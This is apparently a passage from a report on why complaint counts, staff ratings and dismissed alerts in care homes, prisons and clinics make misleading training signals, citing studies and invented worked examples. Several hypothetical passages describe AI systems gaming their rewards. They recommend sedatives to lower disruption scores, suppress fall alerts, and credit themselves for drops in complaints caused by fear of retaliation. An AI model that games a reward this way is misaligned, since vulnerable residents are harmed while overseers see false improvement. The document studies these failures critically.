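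Deference is easier to see in interviews. *Experiences of people with memory disorders and their spouse carers* describes Ilpo, a man whose nurse gave him the same memory test at every appointment. He hated it because it reminded him that he would never recover, but he didn't refuse it or object to the nurse. When he told the interviewer about it, he first acknowledged that he got the help he needed. A compliance measure would record only that he took the test.

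Gratitude can have a similar effect. *Choice dignity and respect*, from Australia's Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, describes research for the regulator in which some people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds saw care as something to be grateful for rather than an entitlement.

### Fear of retaliation in care homes

Reed and colleagues asked 150 residents of 57 Connecticut care residences whether they would worry about retaliation if they complained. Of the 95 in nursing homes, 22 (23%) said they would and 67 said they wouldn't. A few others said they didn't want to complain or get anyone into trouble. Across all the residences, 26% of people who had lived there for more than two years were worried, compared with 13% of those who had arrived within the past year. Some of that gap could be chance, because the sample was small.

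The 23% figure is probably too low. The researchers found some residents through staff, who may have suggested contented ones. People who couldn't express themselves could not take part, and a resident who fears staff may not admit it to a stranger. But the researchers recruited others through an annual forum where residents raise concerns with officials, and these people may have had more to complain about than most.

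Fear of retaliation doesn't prove that retaliation would follow. Reed and colleagues also interviewed seven people in depth. In most of these cases, reporting the mistreatment had resolved it, but some people found the prospect of retaliation as frightening as retaliation itself. One resident refused all further treatment and medication from a nurse after reporting her. A home that measured compliance could have recorded this as refused care.

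The gerontologist Eilon Caspi analysed 100 inspection and complaint reports on nursing homes in 30 American states, according to UConn Today's *They Will Come at Me* (2023). Residents feared eviction, delayed care, physical violence and collective punishment. Some had given up raising concerns after repeatedly failing to change anything, which Caspi compares to learned helplessness. The reports don't show how many residents are afraid. The federal regulator doesn't track fear of retaliation centrally, and the national ombudsman system counts only complaints of retaliation, so neither counts residents who are too frightened to complain.

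For *A Bridge Over Scary Water*, Caspi (2024) interviewed 50 representatives of ombudsman programmes in 32 states. These programmes take up residents' complaints. The representatives said that subtle retaliation was more common than blatant retaliation and harder to prove. For example, a care worker who answers one resident's call bell last can say that the evening was busy. Some staff may not realise that residents see their actions as retaliation. The representatives mostly meet residents who have problems, so they may overestimate how common retaliation is.

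Fear of retaliation can also hide serious abuse. Caspi cites a congressional report about an Ohio resident with cuts to his ear and bruises on his neck and hands. When two staff members asked who had hurt him, he said the man would hurt him again if he told them. He later identified an aide, who confessed.

Most of the relatives interviewed for *Relatives’ experiences with abuse and neglect in Norwegian nursing homes* were afraid to give negative feedback, even though they didn't need staff to wash or feed them. They worried that staff would punish the resident, although only a few reported actual retaliation. In *Choice on the menu in residential aged care*, some residents of Australian homes worried instead that too many complaints might prompt management to close the home, which they could fear even if every member of staff were kind.

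People's general willingness to complain is a poor guide to whether they will. The Australian regulator's research in 2026 included a survey of nearly 2,300 older people and their supporters, many of them outside care homes. Eight in ten said they would feel comfortable raising a concern, but 49% worried about the effect on their relationships or care, and 43% felt an issue had to be serious before they raised it. More people named practical obstacles (67%), such as not knowing whom to tell, finding the process too hard or expecting nothing to change, than social ones (58%), such as the risk to their future care or not wanting to seem difficult.

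### Grievances in California prisons

Prisoners have reason to fear staff, but many complain anyway. For *Inside the Pyramid of Disputes* (2013), Calavita and Jenness interviewed 120 randomly chosen men in three California prisons. More than 61% brought up retaliation. Only 81 men were given the part of the interview with the statement that officers retaliate against people who file grievances, and 70.5% agreed with it. The men described locker searches, missing property and transfers, but they most feared losing their release dates. Those who agreed with the statement may have suffered retaliation themselves, seen it happen to others or only heard about it.

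Even so, 74.2% of the men had filed at least one grievance. Calavita and Jenness argue that prison makes people unusually ready to use formal procedures, because written rules govern almost everything they do. Many of the men said they had no other way to object.

Fear seems to have affected what prisoners filed grievances about. Disrespect from staff was among the problems they named most often, at 38.7%, but they rarely filed grievances against staff. One man who had never filed any said he was too close to going home to risk becoming a target. Another, in a minimum-security unit, said officers there got away with more because every prisoner had a release date to lose. If this one man's opinion is right, a low count of complaints about staff could be a sign that staff are behaving worse.

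Language was another barrier. Only four of the ten men interviewed entirely in Spanish had filed a grievance. The group is tiny, but one would expect a lower filing rate when the forms are hard to read.

Counting resolved grievances wouldn't be much better than counting complaints. Official figures for 2005–06 list 55% of first-level grievances as granted, including those granted only in part. Calavita and Jenness estimate that about 2.4% were granted in full. Some prisoners asked officials to ensure that nobody retaliated against them for filing. The officials replied that nobody would and recorded the grievance as partly granted. An AI system rewarded for resolving complaints could learn to send more replies like that. In *Getting justice while doing time*, from the UCI School of Social Ecology, Jenness objects to a system in which the prison is "the defendant, judge and jury."

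### What a complaint count can mean

The number of complaints depends on how much harm there is and how likely people are to report it:

complaints = harmful events × chance of reporting each one.

Suppose a care home has 100 harmful events in January, and residents report 40 of them, which the home logs as complaints. In February a resident complains about a night worker, and for weeks afterwards staff answer her bell last. The other residents notice. By June there are still 100 harmful events a month, but residents report only 10 of them.

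If an AI system's reward is minus the number of complaints, its reward rises from −40 to −10. If the system also assumes that residents always report the same share of harm, it would calculate that harm has fallen by 75% and attribute the fall to whatever it recommended between January and June. At the new reporting rate, harm could rise to 400 events a month before monthly complaints returned to 40.

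Complaints can also rise when harm falls. Suppose a new manager halves the number of harmful events to 50 a month and wins back the residents' trust, so that they again report 40% of them. The home now logs 20 complaints, twice as many as in June, so the system would learn to avoid what the manager did.

Complaints to regulators about Ohio nursing homes rose by 40% between 2016 and 2021. Applebaum, Bowblis and colleagues (2024), in *Nursing Facility Responses to Growing Consumer Complaints*, treat the rise as a sign that residents and families are dissatisfied, and ask what homes can do to reduce complaints. They may be right about the dissatisfaction, since complaints were associated with staffing levels and staff turnover. But we can't tell from the total alone how much of the rise came from worse care and how much from people becoming more willing to complain.

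Australia's regulator has used its 2026 research to shape a public campaign encouraging older people to speak up. If the campaign works, complaints should rise even if care stays the same. A system trained on complaints made during the campaign might rate every home as having got worse.

Official complaints also tend to come late and cover only some of the problems. Family carers in *Family carers' involvement strategies in response to sub-optimal health services* filed formal complaints when other approaches had failed. One did so after her mother had repeatedly come home injured from short stays at a nursing home. YourLifeChoices' *Most aged care needs unmet* reports that in the 2020 Australian survey, less than 1% of officially raised concerns went to the national regulator, so a developer who trained a system on the regulator's records would miss nearly all of them.

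### Better ways to ask

A reversed question can expose acquiescence, as in the example of the 100 residents, but not fear, because a frightened resident who understands both questions will say that he is happy and that he isn't unhappy.

Either-or questions, such as "Are you happy or sad here?", can't sensibly be answered with "yes", but people may favour whichever option comes first or last. *Wording formats and biases in interview responses by adults with mental retardation*, whose title uses an older term for intellectual disability, compared yes-no, either-or and multiple-choice questions, each with and without pictures of happy or sad faces. The researchers designed each format to reveal its own bias, including effects of word order and answer position. Interviewers can check for order effects by swapping the options for half of the people they ask. If 70% choose "happy" when it comes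 last and 50% when it comes first, the order is affecting the answers.

Open questions do not suggest an answer. According to *Narrative Practice in Investigative Interviews of Individuals With Intellectual Disability*, prompts such as "tell me what happened" consistently bring longer and fuller answers than specific questions. That evidence comes from investigative interviews about crimes, and the method works only with people who can give an account in words.

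People who speak very little need other methods, and these have had mixed results. In *Autism Voices*, researchers interviewed autistic young people, some of whom spoke very little, and tried many ways of helping them answer, only some of which worked. Few participants refused a question outright, but those refusals were often to questions about negative feelings, such as what made them sad. Others steered the conversation to things they liked. If a researcher averaged only the answers given, the group would look happier than it was.

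Who asks the questions also matters. In *Shaping clients' answers*, Antaki, Young and Finlay (2002) studied recordings of care staff interviewing people with learning disabilities and described how the staff departed from neutrality. An outsider has less reason to steer the answers, but people have to believe that the outsider is independent. *We stay silent and keep it in our hearts* reports that patients in Malawi didn't trust hospital ombudsmen with confidential complaints because the ombudsmen were health workers in the same facilities.

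Calavita and Jenness took more precautions. They selected the interviewees themselves, spoke to them where nobody could overhear, and tried to keep the purpose of the research from the officers who escorted them. The interviews averaged just over an hour. Early on, 17.6% of the men said they had no problems in prison, but by the end 96.2% had described at least one. A one-question survey would have produced roughly the first figure. Long private interviews are expensive, though, and few institutions could hold them every month.

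Observation doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak. In the Maryland nursing homes described earlier, researchers who watched residents during activities found signs of pain about twice as often as staff who questioned them. Still, an observer can't tell whether a quiet resident is content or has given up, and may mistake drowsiness for calm.

Interviews and complaints logs can be combined to estimate the chance that a resident reports a harmful event. Suppose independent interviewers speak to half of a home's residents in June and learn of 50 harmful events, 5 of which are also among the home's 10 complaints. Residents therefore seem to have reported 5 in 50, or 10%, and 10 complaints at that rate imply 100 events. This works only if the events that people tell interviewers about are no more likely than others to appear in the complaints log. If 40 of the 100 events happened to residents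 who are too frightened to tell anyone, the interviewers would learn of only 30, still including 5 of the complaints. The estimate would then fall to 10 × 30/5 = 60, leaving out the 40 events that happened to the most frightened residents.

### The danger of discounting answers

Research on how acquiescence, gratitude and fear can distort what dependent people report could give institutions another excuse to ignore them. Many of these people already struggle to be believed. Reed and colleagues quote a report by the Atlanta Legal Aid Society which found that residents were "summarily dismissed as credible witnesses". The children at Medway had the same problem when no CCTV footage backed up their accounts.

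Evidence that residents are afraid is a much stronger reason to discount their silence than to discount their complaints. Suppose staff have mistreated 200 of 1,000 residents. In a home where residents feel free to speak, 40% of the mistreated residents complain, and 1% of the others complain by mistake. In a home where residents are afraid, both rates are a quarter as high.

| | Open home | Frightened home |
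| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct complaints | 80 | 20 |
| Mistaken complaints | 8 | 2 |
| Share of complaints that are correct | 91% | 91% |
| Share of silent residents whom staff have mistreated | 13% | 18% |

A complaint is equally credible in both homes. In the frightened home, however, silence is almost worthless as evidence of good treatment, because 18% of silent residents have been mistreated, compared with 20% of all residents. The numbers are invented, and fear might not reduce true and false complaints equally. But retaliation gives people a reason to keep quiet, and it's hard to see why it would make them complain about things that never happened.

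Deciding what to do with a yes is harder. Suppose a woman with an intellectual disability says yes when asked whether she wants to stay in her home, and a manager who wants to move her puts the answer down to acquiescence. If the manager then asks staff what she wants, they are answering in her place. A better response is to check first whether the way the question was asked led her to say yes. An independent interviewer could ask her on another day what she likes and dislikes about living there, show her pictures of both places, and repeat the choice with their order swapped. If she still chooses to stay, the manager has no good reason to treat her answer as less genuine than anyone else's.

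## Staff judgements and staff convenience as training signals

When a resident can't answer for herself, staff usually answer for her. They also write the incident notes, rate her behaviour, accept or reject a system's advice and dismiss its alerts. A developer can use any of these as a label, the answer a learning system should give for a particular example. Clinically validated labels would be better, but *Not to Cry Wolf* (2018), a paper on false alarms in intensive care, calls the cost of a representative set prohibitive. Staff ratings and dismissals cost almost nothing extra because staff produce them anyway.

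Staff often know residents better than anyone else who could supply a label. A care worker who has washed someone every morning for two years can tell that person's bad days from the good ones. But she has other people to wash too, so her labels may partly reflect how much trouble each resident gave her. The evidence below on ratings and sedation comes from human institutions, while some of the evidence on alerts comes from AI systems in use or tested on past records.

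### Scoring disruption to staff

The Neuropsychiatric Inventory is an interview about symptoms of dementia, and its nursing-home version includes a score for the trouble each symptom causes staff. According to *Individual music therapy for managing neuropsychiatric symptoms for people with dementia*, researchers ask care staff about 12 areas, including agitation, depression and apathy. Staff rate how often each symptom occurs, from 0 to 4, and how severe it is, from 0 to 3. They also rate its "occupational disruptiveness" from 0 to 5, based on how it affects their work routine and emotions.

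Multiplying frequency by severity for each of the 12 areas and adding the results gives a symptom total of up to 144. The disruptiveness scores have a separate total of up to 60, as in *A pilot study of an intergenerational program*.

Suppose staff rate the woman with the bad hip before and after a doctor prescribes a sedative. The scores are invented.

| | Before | On the sedative |
| --- | --- | --- |
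| Agitation (frequency × severity) | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0 |
| Apathy (frequency × severity) | 0 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Symptom total | 8 | 12 |
| Disruptiveness total | 4 | 0 |

If a sedative leaves a woman asleep in her chair, she interrupts nobody, so the disruptiveness total falls to zero while her symptoms get worse. A system rewarded for lowering that total would learn to recommend the sedative. The symptom total would count against the sedative only if staff recognised the drowsiness as a symptom. If they thought she was just resting, both totals would fall to zero.

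Measuring disruption is sensible because a home needs to know which symptoms are wearing its staff out. The inventory also keeps the two totals apart, which everyday notes may not do. In Human Rights Watch's *They Want Docile* (2018), a Texas ombudsman says homes call a resident disruptive if "a person knows her rights". A system trained on everyday notes could get the same label for a woman in pain and a woman who objects to her bedtime.

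### Staff ratings of residents' quality of life

A developer could instead ask staff to rate each resident's quality of life, but staff tend to give lower ratings than residents do. In *Factors Associated with Self and Informant Ratings of the Quality of Life*, 226 of 351 people with dementia in residential care were able to rate their own lives, and staff ratings averaged 7.8 points lower. *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer’s Disease (QoL-AD)* used the same scale in 1,330 cases from home care and nursing care in Europe. People with dementia rated themselves 33.2 on average, carers rated them 29.8, and the two sets of ratings agreed poorly.

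If staff rated everyone exactly 7.8 points too low, a learning system wouldn't be misled, because the best response would still get the highest rating. It is a bigger problem if staff ratings and residents' own ratings depend on different things. In the study of 351 people, residents rated their own lives lower if they were restrained, had fallen or had pain. Staff and relatives gave consistently lower ratings to residents with severe cognitive impairment, falls or neuropsychiatric symptoms, and where the caregiver was distressed. Restraint wasn't consistently linked to lower ratings from them. If staff restrain an agitated man and he goes quiet, his own rating could therefore fall while theirs rises. The study looked at residents at only one point in time, though, so it can't show that restraint made anyone's life worse.

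*More staff = better quality of life for people with dementia* found that nurses' ratings in German shared housing were also much lower for residents with more challenging behaviour, but had no significant link with the number of staff per resident. A system rewarded on ratings like these might gain a lot by making a resident quiet and very little by recommending an extra care worker.

However, agitated people are often miserable, so staff may be right to give them lower ratings. In *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia*, relatives, who don't have to manage residents' agitation at work, also gave higher ratings to less agitated residents.

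Relatives' ratings aren't an obvious replacement for staff ratings. In that study the two correlated only weakly (0.35), and 28% of relatives rated the resident's quality of life as poor, compared with 10.7% of staff. *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) had pooled earlier studies and found no overall difference between relatives' and staff ratings. *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* (Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues, 2020) found that in Japanese home care, nurses' ratings tracked people's own reports more closely than relatives' ratings did. Staff ratings clearly contain information about residents, but a system can also raise them by making residents less trouble.

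### Sedation and workload

The US federal rule in eCFR's *Freedom from abuse, neglect, and exploitation* requires nursing homes to keep residents free from physical or chemical restraints imposed for "discipline or convenience" and not required to treat medical symptoms. Official guidance quoted by Human Rights Watch defines convenience as controlling or managing a resident's behaviour with less effort and not in the resident's best interest. By this definition, staff may save effort if doing so also serves the resident. A reward based on staff approval can't distinguish the two cases, because staff may approve of advice that helps only them as much as advice that also helps the resident.

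Human Rights Watch visited 109 nursing homes in six states in 2016 and 2017 and interviewed 323 people. Most staff insisted that they didn't medicate residents for staff convenience, but a few admitted it. A social worker in Texas said staff gave residents their existing medication before showers so it would be working by then. One resident's sister said the home sedated the resident on her three shower days each week, and that she slept through lunch and supper. Seventeen of 18 ombudsmen thought homes used antipsychotics for convenience. The researchers mostly chose homes with above-average antipsychotic use, so these accounts don't show how common the practice is.

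In Human Rights Watch's *Why are nursing homes drugging dementia patients without their consent* (2018), the report's author suggests that understaffing is perhaps the most significant reason for misuse. The statistical evidence for this is mixed:

- **United States:** *Variation in use of antipsychotic medications in nursing homes*, a systematic review, found more antipsychotic use in homes with fewer registered nurses, but also in homes with more licensed practical nurses, whose training is different.
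- **Poorer American neighbourhoods:** Travers, Hade and colleagues (2024), in *Staffing and Antipsychotic Medication Use in Nursing Homes and Neighborhood Deprivation*, looked at homes with under three hours of nursing per resident per day. Inappropriate antipsychotic use was 19.2% in severely deprived areas and 17.1% elsewhere. Both groups were short of nurses, so the gap between them isn't itself the effect of understaffing.
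- **Austria:** *Psychotropic medication use among nursing home residents in Austria* found no clear link between drug use and the number of residents per caregiver. The estimated odds were higher in both the best- and the worst-staffed homes than in the middle group, and either difference could be chance.
- **England:** in *Psychotropic prescribing for English care home residents with dementia*, the only characteristic of a home associated with drug use was being a nursing home. Residents' verbal agitation, such as shouting, was associated with every class of drug studied.

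Staff distress may affect drug use more than staff numbers do. *Psychotropic drug use among people with dementia* cites a Dutch study that linked staff distress at a patient's agitation to the use of antipsychotics and anti-anxiety drugs. Distressed staff may ask for more drugs, but severe agitation could also cause both the distress and the prescription.

Sedation may not even save work. "If someone is sedated, you need more staff," David Gifford of the American Health Care Association, which represents nursing homes, told the Associated Press (2018). A nurse at a Kansas home that had cut its antipsychotic use told Human Rights Watch that residents had been so drugged they needed wheelchairs, and that they took up less staff time without the drugs. Another Kansas home halved its use in six months without adding nurse aides, though it added staff for activities. Both homes made the change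 successfully, and staff at homes where it failed may have said less about it.

A Californian woman told the Associated Press that homes had sometimes left her mother neglected in a wheelchair for hours after giving her antipsychotics. A sedated resident may need more help but get less because she can't ask for it.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. A sedative can save a care worker an hour this evening but weaken the resident, which creates work for other people over the next few months. If a system learns from whether the evening worker accepts its advice, its labels reflect the hour she saved but not the later work.

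### What a dismissed alert means

Staff have good reasons to ignore alarms. In intensive care, 72–99% of alarms are false positives, according to *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses*. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports that observers saw nurses on a children's ward change the alarm thresholds or switch the alarms off to reduce the beeping. One nurse there said that spending a whole day checking monitors was tiresome. Patients would benefit too if nurses could spend that time with them.

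Developers have therefore tried software that learns how each prescriber responds to alerts and withholds some of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that only single-site studies have shown this to be feasible.

The method relies on dismissals to identify useless alerts. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it compares its system with others. It treats published override rates, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, as close to false-alert rates, though it acknowledges that the number of alerts also affects how often clinicians dismiss them.

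A label based on how staff respond to alerts may depend heavily on who was on duty and how many other alerts came up. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. At that rate, three more reminders per visit would cut acceptance to about a third of its original level. Clinicians who received more repeated reminders also accepted fewer, but those who saw more patients did not. Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts about four times as often as doctors, although both groups dismissed nearly all of them.

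Emergency staff interviewed for *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* said they sometimes ignored alarms because they were busy with something else. A "dismissed" label doesn't record that reason. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* trained a model on two years of alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Its "not accepted" label covered both alerts that a clinician had deliberately overridden and alerts that nobody had acted on.

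Dismissals can look accurate overall but be unreliable for the alerts that matter most. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* used a review of patients' records to judge medication alerts, and found that only 7.3% were clinically appropriate. Doctors responded inappropriately to 6% of all alerts, and nearly two-thirds of those responses were to appropriate alerts. In every 100 alerts, doctors therefore responded wrongly to about four of the seven appropriate ones and about two of the 93 inappropriate ones. If a developer used the responses as labels, 94% of the labels would be right, but those for roughly half of the alerts worth acting on would be wrong.

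Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose sorting overrides by cause. In their example, 35 of 50 primary-care clinicians override a correct recommendation to start a heart-failure drug because they aren't confident about prescribing it. A system that counted each override as a vote against the drug would stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias", meaning suppression of a recommendation, not of a patient's behaviour. Their proposed system gives more weight to skilled clinicians and discards overrides caused by lack of time or staff. They developed the framework at a company already working with clinicians, but have not yet published results validating it.

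Discarding these overrides makes sense. If a care worker rejects a pain assessment because the only nurse who can do it is off until Thursday, the rejection doesn't show that the advice was bad. But staff shortages also affect what people accept. The same worker may accept a sedative because she is alone with 20 residents. If the system discards her rejection and keeps her acceptance, it will still learn to favour sedatives.

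Singh and colleagues also point out that once a system stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so the system gets no feedback to correct it if stopping was a mistake. They suggest occasionally showing recommendations that the system has learned to rate poorly, and checking its advice against patients' later outcomes. In a care home, though, the easiest outcome to check would often be the incident count, which sedation can also lower.

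### A reward for accepted alerts

Suppose a night-time monitoring system alerts staff when a resident may have fallen. Residents fall 10 times in a month, and the developer can set a lower or higher alert threshold. Staff accept every real alert and dismiss every false one. The system gains 1 point for an accepted alert and loses 1 for a dismissed one. In the last column, it also loses *m* points for each fall it misses. All the numbers are invented.

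| Setting | Alerts | Real | Score | Score with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower threshold | 200 | 10 | 10 − 190 = −180 | −180 |
| Higher threshold | 40 | 7 | 7 − 33 = −26 | −26 − 3*m* |
| No alerts | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10*m* |

Without the penalty, the system scores highest by never alerting anyone. The higher threshold scores better than no alerts only if 7*m* is more than 26, so *m* must exceed about 3.7. The lower threshold scores better than the higher one only if 3*m* is more than 154, so *m* must exceed about 51.

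A penalty of 51 may be easier to judge in hours. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the lower threshold adds 13 hours and 20 minutes of staff work a month and finds three more falls, which is a little under four and a half hours per additional fall. A resident lying on the floor with a broken hip would probably think that worthwhile, but a night worker might reasonably disagree, particularly if the checks keep her from helping other residents.

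The penalty also works only if someone finds the missed falls by other means, such as regular checks, hospital records or a second sensor. If staff discover only one missed fall in five, and the chance is the same at every setting, the system loses *m*/5 per missed fall on average. The two values of *m* must then rise to about 19 and 257.

Developers could replace the points total with the percentage of alerts that staff accept. In the example, the lower threshold scores 5% and the higher one 17.5%, but a system that sent one correct alert and missed nine falls would score 100%.

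*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that doctors accepted 56.55% of alerts from MedGuard, an AI system in clinical use that checks prescriptions. MedGuard raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, or about 10,000. The high acceptance rate suggests that doctors found many alerts useful, but it doesn't show how many errors the system missed in the other roughly 428,000 prescriptions. Doctors could also respond to an alert by adding a missing diagnosis instead of changing the prescription. That is the right response if the patient has the condition, but some American nursing homes added false diagnoses to justify antipsychotics.

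### The buyer's preferences

Managers usually decide whether to renew the contract, rather than the care workers who answer the alerts, and they also have to think about overtime, inspections and complaints from families. A manager who compares the two thresholds will quickly notice 160 fewer interruptions a month. She may never hear of the three extra missed falls, or may not connect them with the software. If she renews the contract for the quieter product, she selects for fewer alerts, much as in the six-month product comparison described earlier.

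How a buyer earns money can also affect the labels. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a clinic paid for each appointment has a financial reason to refer a heart patient to a specialist, even when its own doctor could start treatment. A system trained on the clinic's overrides would learn to recommend referrals. Singh and colleagues argue for contracts that pay for patient outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure. Blood pressure is hard to improve by neglecting the patient, a protection that a care contract paying for a low incident count wouldn't have.

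In an older example from American healthcare, researchers measured how a convenient label misdirected care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial AI system that selected patients with complex needs for extra help. The system used predicted healthcare costs to represent need. Cost is a convenient label because insurers already record it, and organisations that buy such systems often want to reduce it.

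The system predicted costs accurately, but Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care. The system therefore underestimated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Low spending, like a quiet night in a care home, was ambiguous because it could mean that a patient was well or that she wasn't getting treatment.

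This system had not learned to suppress anyone's behaviour, so the study is evidence only about the choice of label. The researchers found the error by comparing the system's scores with a separate measure of health, the number of chronic conditions each patient had. They then worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. To run the same kind of check on a system trained on staff ratings, a developer would need evidence that doesn't come from those staff, such as hospital records or independent observations of residents in pain.

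## Controlled trials that reduced distress, falls or conflict

The incident counts described above mostly fell for bad reasons, or for reasons nobody could establish. Controlled trials provide better evidence that counts can also fall because people are better off. In the trials below, researchers randomly assigned whole wards or care homes to a new way of working or to a comparison group, and measured more than the count they hoped to lower. The trials of ward routines, pain treatment, falls prevention and antipsychotic review studied institutions run by people, and the last trial tested an AI system, a robot seal.

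### Safewards

Safewards is a package of ten small changes to how nurses treat patients on psychiatric wards. For example, nurses say something good about each patient at shift handover, keep a crate of stress toys and soothing music for agitated patients, and reassure everyone after a frightening incident. Bowers, James and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing conflict and containment rates on acute psychiatric wards*, tested Safewards on 31 wards at 15 hospitals in and around London. Sixteen wards used Safewards, and the other 15 had a staff health programme with pedometers and healthy snacks. The researchers told staff in both groups to expect safer wards.

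At the end of every shift, the nurse in charge filled in a form that counted conflict and containment separately. Conflict covered 22 kinds of event, such as verbal aggression, self-harm and attempts to abscond. Containment covered eight kinds of staff response, including seclusion, restraint and coerced medication. If a ward had reduced conflict by restraining people more often, its containment count should have risen.

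On shifts with any events, Safewards wards had 15% fewer conflict events and 23% fewer containment events than the comparison wards. The share of shifts with no events didn't change significantly. The original paper gave 26.4% for containment, which Bowers and colleagues corrected in their *Corrigendum* (2016).

The form also helps with the fourth route to a lower count, where staff don't record the event. In an ordinary incident log, a quiet shift looks the same as a shift whose incidents nobody wrote down. In this trial, staff filled in a form with zeros for a quiet shift, so a missing form showed that the shift had gone unrecorded. Bowers and colleagues point out that studies based on incident reports never appear to have missing data. In the last eight weeks of their trial, 55% of forms were missing on the comparison wards and 57% on the Safewards wards.

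If nurses on Safewards wards skipped the form mainly after bad shifts, the benefit might not be real. The researchers tested this by looking at the extra forms that went missing after the trial began. The effect on conflict would disappear if the shifts with those missing forms averaged two more conflict events than recorded shifts on Safewards wards, but no more than recorded shifts on comparison wards. For containment, one more event would be enough. Safewards wards initially averaged 5.2 conflict events and 1.3 containment events per shift, so the bias would have to be large and one-sided. That seems unlikely, but it is possible because over half the forms were missing.

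The trial also gives a reason to be wary of staff reports. Researchers who visited the wards several times a week scored the visible evidence of Safewards at 38% of the maximum, while staff who returned a questionnaire reported using 89% of the package. Some of the changes left nothing for a visitor to see, so the true figure may lie in between. Nobody collected data from patients, so we don't know whether they felt safer.

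Later evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion* notes criticism of the trial's methods and mentions promising results from Australia and Germany. *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation* describes a before-and-after study in which coercive measures were already declining before Safewards began, so the later decline can't all be attributed to Safewards.

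### Treating pain

The woman with the bad hip needed pain treatment, and one trial tested roughly that approach. In *Efficacy of treating pain to reduce behavioural disturbances*, Husebo, Ballard and colleagues (2011) studied 352 residents with moderate to severe dementia and disturbed behaviour in 18 Norwegian nursing homes. For eight weeks, one group received stepwise pain treatment with paracetamol, the opioids morphine and buprenorphine, or pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain. Agitation fell significantly compared with usual care. *Pharmacological and non-pharmacological prevention and management of delirium* reports that scores on the agitation item of the Neuropsychiatric Inventory (0 to 12) fell by 2.6 points with treatment and 0.5 without.

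The entry criteria listed in *The Interactive Relationship between Pain, Psychosis, and Agitation in People with Dementia* cover dementia and behaviour but don't require a diagnosis of pain. This makes the result more useful to homes where staff don't know who is in pain. However, the researchers excluded residents whose main symptom was severe aggression, whom staff may be most tempted to sedate.

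Opioids and pregabalin can also make people drowsy, so some of the fall in agitation could have come from sedation, even though the doctors meant to treat an underlying cause. Pain scores fell too, but sedation can also hide the signs of pain. Measures of alertness and daily activity are better for distinguishing pain relief from sedation.

National Elf Service's *treating pain in dementia reduces agitation* advises caution because the trial lacked proper blinding, so the expectations of people who knew which residents were getting the treatment could have affected the results. The trial is still much better evidence than the weak link between pain and agitation in the Florida records.

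### Preventing falls without keeping people still

A care home could cut falls by keeping residents in their chairs, the same danger that non-payment for falls created in American hospitals. Logan, Horne and colleagues (2021), in *Multifactorial falls prevention programme compared with usual care in UK care homes*, checked for this danger in a trial with 1,657 residents of 84 homes in England. In 39 of the homes, a falls specialist trained staff for an hour, and staff then assessed each resident's risks and wrote a plan. For instance, they might offer a dehydrated resident smoothies or adapt her cup.

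Between 91 and 180 days after the trial began, homes with the programme recorded 6.0 falls per 1,000 resident days, compared with 10.4 in the other homes. The rate was 43% lower, or 37% lower after adjustment for how often residents had fallen before.

| At 180 days | Programme | Usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical activity (0–21, higher is more active) | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| Independence in daily life (0–20, higher is more independent) | 8.1 | 7.5 |

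After adjustment for starting scores, residents' activity and dependence were nearly the same in the two groups, and the margin of error allows for a loss of only about 0.3 points in activity. Deaths over the year were also similar, at 30% and 32%. The fall count therefore dropped without any sign that staff had kept residents still.

The programme seems to have worked mainly by preventing repeat falls, which makes sense because it asked staff to look for patterns in a resident's earlier falls. In the programme homes, 27% of residents fell at least once, compared with 30% in the other homes, a difference that could be due to chance. But residents who fell did so about 1.8 times on average in the programme homes and 2.9 times in the others.

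The staff who recorded falls and rated residents' independence knew which group their home was in. Researchers who didn't know which homes were in which group checked the care records against incident forms and records of ambulance visits and hospital admissions. Logan and colleagues argue that a programme about falls would, if anything, lead staff to record more of them, which would make the benefit look smaller.

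Hospital data on fractures are harder for a home to influence, but they don't clearly confirm the result. In the first six months, when recorded falls differed most, 4.3% of residents in the programme homes and 4.8% of the others had a fracture. In the second six months the figures were 1.5% and 3.8%, although the difference in falls was no longer significant. There were too few fractures for the trial to give a reliable answer about them.

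There is good evidence of a reduction in falls at six months but little at a year. The effect may have faded because staff lost interest, or the trial may have been unable to detect it because so many residents had died.

### What happens when antipsychotics stop

A home that actually cuts its antipsychotic use could still harm residents if the drugs were meeting a need that nobody then meets in another way. A trial in the Well-Being and Health for People with Dementia (WHELD) programme tested this in 16 UK nursing homes with 277 residents.

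Staff in every home received training in person-centred care, which builds a resident's care around her own history and needs. The researchers then assigned homes at random to three additions:

- **Antipsychotic review:** training and reminders for doctors to reconsider each prescription.
- **Social interaction:** about an hour a week of activities chosen for each resident.
- **Exercise:** about an hour a week of walking, dancing or other enjoyable movement.

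Each addition went to eight homes, and most homes got more than one. This factorial design lets researchers estimate the effect of each addition alone and in combination.

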